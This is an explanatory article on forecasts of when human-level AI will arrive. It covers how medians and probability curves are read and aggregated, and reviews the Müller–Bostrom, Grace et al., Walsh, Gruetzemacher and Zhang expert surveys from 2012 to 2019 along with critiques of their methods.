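# AI timeline forecasts from surveys, forecasting platforms and researchers: how their medians moved from 2012 to 2025

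## What a forecast of human-level AI states

AI timeline forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence of a stated level will first exist. This level, loosely called "human-level AI", is usually close to human ability across a wide range of work. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how far off computing at adult human level was. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe his poll as a forerunner of their own survey of 2012 and 2013. Since that survey, forecasts have appeared often enough, and with enough numbers, to track how they moved.

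Most forecasts of human-level AI come from four kinds of forecaster. The first is researchers who publish in AI and are invited to answer a survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and warn that expertise in AI research may not bring any skill at forecasting. The second is users of open platforms, chiefly Metaculus, which takes probabilities from anyone who joins, publishes a median that gives recent entries more weight, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. The third is skilled forecasters selected for their accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions, such as the Samotsvety team or the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. The fourth is specialists who build models to calculate a date, for instance by estimating when the computing power to train a sufficiently capable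 system will become affordable. Some people forecast in more than one way. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sorted ten well-known forecasts into "model-based" and "judgment-based" and listed the analyst Ajeya Cotra under both, because she published a model in 2020 and a personal forecast later.

### A curve over years

A full forecast of human-level AI gives, for every future year, the probability that it will have arrived by then. A single-year answer such as "2040" leaves out most of this information. Plotted against time, the probabilities form a cumulative distribution, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the year of arrival. The curve starts near zero and never falls. If it levels off below 100%, the remainder is the forecaster's probability that human-level AI never arrives.

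Such a curve gives the probability of human-level AI by any given year, and the year by which any given probability is reached. Surveys usually ask for the years at which the curve crosses 10%, 50% and 90%, and the 50% point is the median year. Some questionnaires fix the probabilities and ask for years, while others fix the years (10, 20 and 50 years ahead, say) and ask for probabilities. Both formats should produce the same curve, but Grace and colleagues report that fixing the years has produced later forecasts in each of their surveys. They do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

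A median of 2040 means that the forecaster thinks arrival by 2040 exactly as likely as arrival after it, with "never" counted as after. She need not think 2040 the likeliest single year, and she should be only mildly surprised if 2040 passes with nothing to show. Nor is 2040 her "expected" year in the statistician's sense, which is the mean. Timeline curves are lopsided, since the AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive centuries late, and a long tail of late dates drags the mean well past the median. (With any probability on "never", there is no finite mean at all.)

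In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), the median forecast was July 2032. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before late November 2027, less than five years before the median, and another quarter after December 2041, more than nine years after it. They put 1.4% on dates beyond 2199. A newspaper that reported this forecast as "AI expected in 2032" would omit that half of the probability lay outside a fourteen-year window.

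A median year should also be reported with the date of the forecast. A median of 2040 was 27 years away in 2013 and is 14 years away in 2026. If successive forecasts give the same median year, this distance shrinks by a year each year.

Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data of Grace and colleagues, recommends in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that headlines quote two points on the probability curve, such as the 20% and 80% years, instead of the median, so that readers don't mistake a range of possible years for a single predicted date. This is good advice for a single forecast, but it is hard to follow when comparing forecasts across more than a decade, because the median is often the only point that two series have in common.

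### From many forecasters to one number

Groups add a complication that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose three invented forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, give these probabilities that human-level AI exists by each year:

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 92% |
| Cleo | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 24% | 41% | 50% | 56% | 79% |

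Their individual medians are 2030, 2040 and 2100, and the median of those medians is 2040. The other way to combine the same three forecasts is to average their probabilities for each year, as in the bottom row, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. That year is 2050, a decade later.

The two methods also react differently to extreme views. Suppose Cleo becomes much more sceptical, with a median of 2500 and essentially no chance of arrival before 2060. The median of medians stays at 2040 because she is still later than Ben. The averaged curve loses the few percentage points she contributed and crosses 50% around 2053. Averaging the median years would be far more sensitive to her change, with the result moving from 2057 to 2190.

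The mean and median also differ in real surveys. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. They explain that outliers could only be late, since their form accepted any year up to 5000. They excluded "never" answers from both figures. Only the median could have included them, by counting them as later than any date.

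Müller and Bostrom's 2040 figure is a median of individual medians. The headline figures come from a different method in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, who take three points from each respondent, fit a gamma curve to them, average the curves' probabilities for each year, and report the year when the average reaches 50%. Respondents never see the curves fitted to their answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski found some poor fits, including one that turned a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%, but the aggregate hardly moved when he substituted curves that matched every answer exactly.

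Taking the median of the probabilities in each year, instead of the mean that Grace and colleagues use, made a larger difference. The median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it, so its probability was concentrated in fewer years. The table above shows the same pattern. Ben's probability is the median in every column, and it is below the mean in 2030 (20% against 24%) and above it from 2040 on. Adamczewski prefers the median because it is convenient, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

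The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around their aggregate curve shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view. It narrows as more people answer, whether or not they agree. Respondents disagree so much that, according to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

### What has to arrive

Two forecasts can differ by decades because the forecasters disagree about AI or because they are predicting different events. The least demanding definition in common use comes from Müller and Bostrom, who coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They later conceded that they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do.

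Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They exclude tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and tell respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. They ask separately about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have consistently placed full automation of labour decades after HLMI, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the two milestones should therefore fall close together.

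Forecasting platforms need a test that someone can check. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine. In an adversarial Turing test, they ask hard questions meant to expose it. Samotsvety's version, as quoted by Epoch AI, pits the machine against "a top-5% human who has access to experts on various topics". Metaculus has run questions on general AI with both a weaker and a stronger set of tests. An early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* combines an easier Turing test with a common-sense language benchmark, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game, and describes this as arguably a somewhat lower bar than an adversarial test. The stronger question, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires, among other things, a two-hour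 adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

Cotra defines "transformative AI" as software that has at least as profound an impact on the world as the industrial revolution did, without setting a test of ability.

| What has to arrive | Used by | Physical work included? | Must it beat humans on cost? | Must the world have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
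| Most professions, at the level of a typical human | Müller and Bostrom | Where the profession involves it | No | No |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert-level adversarial Turing test | Samotsvety | No | No | No |
| Impact on the scale of the industrial revolution | Cotra | Not necessarily | Not stated | Yes |

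The milestones in the top three rows run from weakest to strongest. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do most professions passably, so the weaker milestone cannot come later. The Turing test has no fixed place in this order. Müller and Bostrom thought that their HLMI would very likely imply passing a classic Turing test, but an expert-level test is harder. However, the expert-level test requires neither physical work nor lower costs than human workers, so a system that can only converse could pass it before machines could do the work of plumbers and nurses. The most likely order is therefore the weaker Metaculus bundle, then the expert Turing test and most professions (in either order), and finally every task and every occupation.

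Forecasters disagree about whether transformative AI would come before or after human-level AI. Cotra argued that it would come earlier than AI that can do "every task", because machines that only complement human workers could transform the world. Superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament took the opposite view. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that, in a follow-up survey, they gave transformative AI by 2070 less than a third of the probability they gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same year.

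Part of this conflict comes from wording. The follow-up survey counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, and world output has never grown nearly that fast, during the industrial revolution or since. The rest is a disagreement about economics. People who expect partial automation to raise output enormously will date the impact before the full capability, while those who expect slow adoption or a few persistent human bottlenecks will date it afterwards, perhaps long afterwards. Epoch AI put forecasts of general and of transformative AI into one table and told readers to treat the combined figures with extra caution. That is about as much as anyone can do, because nobody has a way to convert forecasts from one definition to the other.

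### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues use the same words for their question about tasks but not for the one about occupations. The assumption excludes wars, pandemics and collapses, which generally makes the forecast date earlier. For example, a forecaster might give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 if science continues without disruption. If she also sees a 20% chance of a major disruption before then, and would give only 10% by 2040 in that case, her unconditional probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Her unconditional median is therefore later than 2040, though a survey that makes this assumption would record 2040.

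A condition such as "given arrival before 2100" has a stronger effect, because it excludes both arrival after 2100 and "never" answers. The conditional probability for a given year is the probability of arrival by that year divided by the probability of arrival by 2100. Ada, Ben and Cleo's averaged curve reaches 41% by 2040 and 79% by 2100. Given arrival before 2100, the figure for 2040 becomes 41/79, or 52%, and the median moves from 2050 to about 2039, although none of the three has changed their forecast. The more a group doubts that the AI will arrive this century, the more such a condition makes its timeline look shorter.

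Conditions also affect whether a forecast can be judged right or wrong. When the condition of a conditional question fails, Metaculus annuls the forecast and scores nobody. The surveys have no such procedure, and their wording does not define a major disruption. A world war would presumably count, but respondents each had to decide whether a legal ban on training large models would count too.

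## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012 and 2013

Before 2012, most surveys of when researchers expected human-level AI polled conference attendees, and the answers depended heavily on which conference it was. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never", according to results that Müller and Bostrom later obtained and published.

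Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report much earlier dates from a 2009 conference for researchers working directly on AGI. They surveyed 21 attendees, whose median answers gave AI a 50% chance of passing a Turing test by 2040 and of doing Nobel-quality science by 2045. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding, the attendees changed their dates by only a few years. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, says in its summary *AGI-09 Survey* that the attendees were experts but probably unusually optimistic ones.

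*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports on 35 forms collected at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. The forms asked when a machine could replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. These are later than the 2009 dates for the Turing test, but the milestone was harder, so the gap may overstate how much the two groups disagreed. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and the group self-selected.

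### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied predictions published since 1950 instead of polling one group at one time. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI for them, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the source gave a range.

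Of the 62 predictions that they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. They had expected as much, because people get good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that kind of feedback. (They also tested the joke that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.)

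Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that no column in their data separated the two groups. They had apparently used a column that recorded the method behind each prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

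Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. They put it more than 75 years ahead in 8% of their predictions, compared with 23% for the others. He called the data "incredibly sparse", and the new figures don't show whether experts are more accurate than other people. The comparison with failed predictions was also weak evidence, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which rules out most of the long-range ones. But the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers matters for Müller and Bostrom's survey, because their largest group of respondents came from AGI conferences.

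### How the survey worked

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a larger sample than the earlier polls and a repeatable questionnaire. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), their own term for a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups and put others off. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

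The form had four questions about AI and three about the respondent. The first question asked which research approaches, from a list that ranged from logic-based systems to whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), might contribute most to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom put this first so that people would think about what HLMI required before estimating when it would arrive. Respondents then had to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability "for such HLMI to exist", or tick a box marked "never".

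Two people ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from their medians, which hardly affects the 50% date but makes the 90% date too early as a summary of the whole sample. If all 170 respondents answered the question, the published 90% median lies between the 71st and 72nd earliest answers. Counting "never" as later than any year would move it to between the 85th and 86th.

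They invited four groups:

- **PT-AI** consisted of people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most were theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress. They received the questionnaire in November 2012, more than a year after the event.
- **AGI** consisted of participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one organised and the other hosted by Müller and Bostrom. Most did technical work. The hosts announced the poll at the meeting and sent it about ten days later.
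- **EETN** is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get individual addresses and wrote to its mailing list in April 2013.
- **TOP100** consisted of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

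Except in the EETN group, each person received an email with a unique link, followed by up to two reminders. Anyone who belonged to two groups received one invitation and was counted in both, so the 170 responses came from slightly fewer than 170 people. Each cell in the table gives the median year, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
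| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

Some figures in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* differ from the paper's. It gives the PT-AI response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who answered, and it repeats the combined medians in the TOP100 row. The results page on the PT-AI conference website agrees with the paper.

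The combined median is 2040 largely because of the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, so Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the 50% date as "around 2040-2050". The TOP100 group's mean is a year earlier than the AGI group's, although its median is ten years later. A few extreme answers can cause this in samples this small. Making one answer a thousand years later would raise the mean of 72 answers by about 14 years.

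Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence would follow, meaning machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Assuming that HLMI existed, the median respondent gave this a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty (the means were 19% and 62%). The groups differed more on this question than on HLMI itself, with a thirty-year median of 90% in the AGI group and 50% in the TOP100 group of most-cited researchers. The abstract's statement that experts "expect" superintelligence in less than thirty years therefore does not hold for the TOP100 group.

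### Objections and replies

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group came from AGI conferences and also had the highest response rate. Oren Etzioni had similar doubts about the sample and in March 2016 sent his own survey to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. His question differed too much for a clean comparison, but his results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's 90% dates.

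The group medians suggest that this objection can account for a difference of roughly a decade at most. Leaving out the AGI group would move the 50% date from about 2040 to about 2050. This is a substantial change, but the remaining groups would still expect HLMI well before the end of the century.

People who refused to answer are a harder problem, because their views could be quite different from those of people who answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". In response, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from TOP100 gave 50% dates that averaged about 2025, about 25 years before their group's median. The one from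 PT-AI gave a date slightly earlier than that group's mean but decades later than its median.

Müller and Bostrom concluded that they "found no support" for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. Even this conclusion is generous, because the other 25 people still did not respond, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view would most likely be among them. Müller and Bostrom had written in their invitation to the TOP100 group that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody took part, but 71 of the 100 did not.

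Nobody checked how carefully the respondents thought, either. They were told in the invitation that the form would take only a few minutes, and they were not asked for reasons. Some answers suggest haste. On the opening question, 17.8% of respondents, or about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date. Unless the others skipped the date question, more than twenty people indicated that no method would help to build HLMI and then gave a year by which it was as likely as not to exist. They may have misread the option.

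A different question might also have produced a very different date. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes an informal poll in which the economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At that pace, most fields would need more than 200 years to reach human ability. Progress may not be steady, but Hanson at least asked experts about progress they had seen.

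Müller and Bostrom answered doubts about the quality of the forecasts by saying that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not obtain well-founded predictions, which concedes most of the objection. They still cited the dates as a reason for research into the effects of superintelligence. They then offered a more modest argument for the same research that did not depend on dates, which was that they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

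### Muehlhauser's case for the TOP100 group

In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) argued that only the TOP100 answers were worth singling out. In the other surveys, he wrote, most participants were not AI scientists, were researchers and enthusiasts already devoted to human-level AI, or had not been selected by an objective criterion. A ranking by citations avoids these faults, so he took 2050 as the expert median. He also counted the two late replies from the TOP100 group as slight evidence against non-response bias.

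He is right that this was the best sample available, but it favoured people whose main work was already old, because Microsoft's ranking counted citations from all years. They were not obviously better placed than younger researchers to see what neural networks were about to do. Respondents as a whole were not especially excited by neural networks, which 40% named as a likely contributor to HLMI, compared with 48% for cognitive science.

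Muehlhauser did not put much weight on the TOP100 figures either. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems to need a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. The survey's combined median falls within this range, and also fits the old complaint that AI is always thirty years away. He had sometimes persuaded other forecasters to change part of their reasoning, but their overall dates rarely moved. He answered the question in his title with "Very little", and his own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2025 to 2135.

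### The 10% date of 2022

The combined 10% date passed without a machine that could do most human professions. In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, which defined HLMI more strictly, the aggregate forecast for the 10% date was 2029.

The absence of HLMI by 2022 is only weak evidence about whether Müller and Bostrom's respondents were good forecasters. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then, and so gave a 90% chance to what happened. A sceptic who gave HLMI a 1% chance would have given 99% to the same outcome, which is 1.1 times as much. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by 52% to 48%. Having 170 respondents does not strengthen the evidence, because all of them were forecasting the same event.

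The absence of HLMI by 2022 does, however, push the rest of the forecast later. With the first 10% of the probability gone, the new median is the year when the original curve reaches 55%, halfway through the remaining 90%. A straight line between the survey's 50% date of 2040 and its 90% date of 2075 reaches 55% in about 2044. This figure is rough because it treats three separate medians as one person's curve. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that Müller and Bostrom collected probability distributions but analysed them only with descriptive statistics. A respondent who held those three dates in 2013, and learned nothing afterwards except that HLMI had not arrived by 2022, should still have moved the median later by about four years. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers had a median of 2061, more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but it also had a different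 sample and a stricter definition.

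## Surveys of machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2019

The 2061 figure comes from a survey that Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran with three academic colleagues in May and June 2016. They wrote to every author who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They did not draw on the AGI conferences that had supplied so many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports an aggregate forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

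The survey team deliberately made the definition of HLMI stricter, changing it from most professions to every task. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they did this partly because they feared that earlier respondents had read the term as a fairly low level of performance.

The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues also compared public data on those who answered with data on 399 authors who did not. Respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700, against 4,500). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which understates them, but neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's HLMI date, so the differences probably did little to bias the forecasts.

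Researchers' forecasts varied with where they took their first degree. The aggregate forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America, so the overall figure of 45 years combines groups that are decades apart. Respondents seem to have been unaware of this gap, since more than half of those asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

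### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues assigned each respondent at random to one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. (The paper lists 10, 25 and 50 years, but AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has 10, 20 and 40 for this question. The 40 was a typing error for 50.)

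Take an invented respondent, Dana, whose three answers match the medians in the fixed-probabilities format: 15, 40 and 100 years. The next step is to draw a gamma curve through her answers. Its two adjustable numbers are a shape, which controls how slowly the probability builds up at first, and a scale, which stretches the curve along the time axis. Grace and colleagues chose the pair that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. For Dana, a shape of 2 and a scale of 24.5 years come close to the best fit, and the curve is then

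F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/24.5) × e^(−t/24.5)

where t is the number of years after 2016. At 15, 40 and 100 years, the curve gives 12.6%, 48.6% and 91.4%. It misses her answers by 2.6, 1.4 and 1.4 percentage points, and the squares of these gaps add up to about 11. The curve reaches 50% after 41 years, a year later than she said.

Eli, another invented respondent, gives the median answers from the fixed-years format: 1% in 10 years, 10% in 20 and 30% in 40. The same formula with 36.5 in place of 24.5 roughly fits his answers. The last step is to average the two curves year by year.

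| Years after 2016 | Dana's answer | Dana's curve | Eli's answer | Eli's curve | Average of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 6% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 15 | 10% | 13% | | 6% | 10% |
| 20 | | 20% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 40 | 50% | 49% | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| 50 | | 60% | | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 91% | | 76% | 84% |

Eli's curve reaches 50% after 61 years, and the average of the two curves reaches it after 50 years. (Letting the curve's shape vary, as Grace and colleagues did, would make Eli's date a couple of years earlier.) Grace and colleagues averaged hundreds of real curves, and that average reached 50% after 45 years, which gives the headline date of 2061.

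Eli never named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI. His highest answer was 30%, and everything beyond 40 years comes from the formula. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so if Eli thought HLMI would quite likely never arrive, his fitted curve would not reflect that. A good part of the headline median therefore rests on extrapolation.

The two question formats produced very different results at 40 years, the only point where they can be compared directly. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 40 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. In a regression on individual forecasts, the fixed-probabilities format shortened the forecast time to HLMI by about 29%. Because respondents were assigned to the formats at random, the difference can be attributed to the format.

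### Every task by 2061, every occupation by 2138

A smaller group of respondents received questions about occupations in place of the HLMI question. They dated the point at which machines could fully automate four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then they named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to go, and dated that too. Only after this did they forecast the full automation of labour. The aggregate forecast gave this a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138. (A later paper by the same group puts the 2016 figure at 2136.)

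AI Impacts published the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| Every occupation | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% |

These answers are inconsistent. A machine that beats people at every task would also beat them at the tasks of AI research, yet the typical date for automating AI researchers was ten years later than the date for every task. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so no respondent had to reconcile them. The gap between the two sets of answers recurred in later rounds of the survey and has always exceeded sixty years. In their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for it, though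 they mention several possible explanations.

One possible explanation is the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, which preceded only the HLMI question, but it cannot explain much of the gap. At 20 years, the median chance was 10% for the question about every task and 0.01% for the question about every occupation, a thousandfold difference. If the instruction alone caused this, respondents would have to put the chance of a major disruption within 20 years at 99.9%. Both headline forecasts would then be sound, and a reader would only need to choose between a conditional and an unconditional forecast.

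The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Respondents who had just thought about surgeons, and then about the hardest job they could name, gave almost the same dates for all occupations as for that one job. They may have anchored on it. But full automation does require machines to do the hardest job, and the HLMI group was not prompted to think of hard cases. If question order explains the gap, 2061 is the less reliable figure, because respondents gave it before considering what "every task" includes.

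Respondents may also have meant different things by tasks and occupations. They might have pictured a task as a short, well-specified piece of work, and an occupation as also involving responsibility, judgement about what to do next, and dealings with other people. Both forecasts could then be sincere and consistent with each other. Citing 2061 as the year when machines could replace workers would still be misleading, because the group asked about workers gave 2138.

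In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander argues that most people have no settled answer to most questions and make one up when asked, so small changes of wording can have large effects. A researcher who builds vision programs may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. The survey's data partly support him. When asked how much they had thought about when HLMI or something similar would arrive, 33% of respondents said "a little" or "very little", though 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal". If Alexander is right, neither headline reflects a belief respondents held before the survey, and a change of a few years between rounds means very little.

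Alexander's explanation and question order fit well together, since people without a firm view are the ones a preceding question can sway. The size of the effect also supports both, because wording made more difference than even the largest gap the survey found between groups of respondents. Respondents educated in Asia, who gave the earliest HLMI dates, put full automation of labour 104 years away, while North Americans, who gave the latest HLMI dates, put HLMI 74 years away.

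The 2061 figure nevertheless came to be treated as the survey's main result. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 round, which asked the same two questions. Six quoted only the forecast for tasks, one quoted both forecasts, none quoted only the forecast for occupations, and the other thirteen quoted neither. He recommends pooling the answers into a single forecast, with equal weight on each question. That is reasonable if the gap is an accident of wording, but it would mix forecasts of two different events if respondents distinguished jobs from tasks.

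### Walsh's and Gruetzemacher's surveys

Two smaller surveys used other definitions. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, suspected that AGI enthusiasts had skewed Müller and Bostrom's median early. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts in early 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts. Among a third group, 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, the median was 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's.

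Walsh's respondents chose a year from a list that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and he interpolated between the options, so the 2061 figure is much less precise than it looks. They had also just judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. The 2016 results suggest that thinking about particular jobs leads people to forecast later dates. If so, Walsh's occupation questions may have had a similar but milder effect.

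Walsh used a weaker definition of HLMI than Grace and colleagues, although they describe his question as "almost identical to ours" and cite him as evidence that their result holds beyond machine learning. The two groups of researchers surveyed gave nearly the same date for milestones of quite different difficulty, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

*Forecasting Transformative AI*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University, reports 164 complete responses from attendees approached at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Respondents estimated when AI systems could collectively perform 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks in people's paid work at least as well as a typical human. The median estimates for an even chance of reaching each level were 10, 25 and 50 years, or 2028, 2043 and 2068. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than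 those at ICML and IJCAI, as the AGI group had in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

The forecast time doubled when the threshold rose from 90% to 99% of tasks. This is the most direct evidence that definitions affect forecasts, since the same people answered both questions. But the questions appeared in ascending order on successive pages, so someone who had just written "25 years" for 90% of tasks could see that the answer for 99% should be larger, and may have added a round number.

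### The same researchers three years later

Baobao Zhang, one of the 2016 team, helped run a follow-up survey in the autumn of 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes two samples. For the main one, the team contacted all 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2018. About 20% responded, and 289 people gave usable forecasts of HLMI.

In the 2019 survey, HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when machines can collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person in that line of work. This milestone is easier to reach than the 2016 one, because machines can fall short on almost a tenth of tasks and need not be cheaper than human workers. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060.

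Zhang and colleagues also changed the aggregation. They still fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then drew a single curve from the median shape and median scale. Outliers affect this curve less than they affect an average. The new method moved the median year from 2061 to 2058 for the 2016 data and hardly changed it for the 2019 data. Under this method, the median was 42 years after the 2016 survey and 41 years after the 2019 survey, although the milestone had become easier.

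Zhang and colleagues found the format effect again, and it was larger. They report that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter, but their regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a reduction of about 43%.

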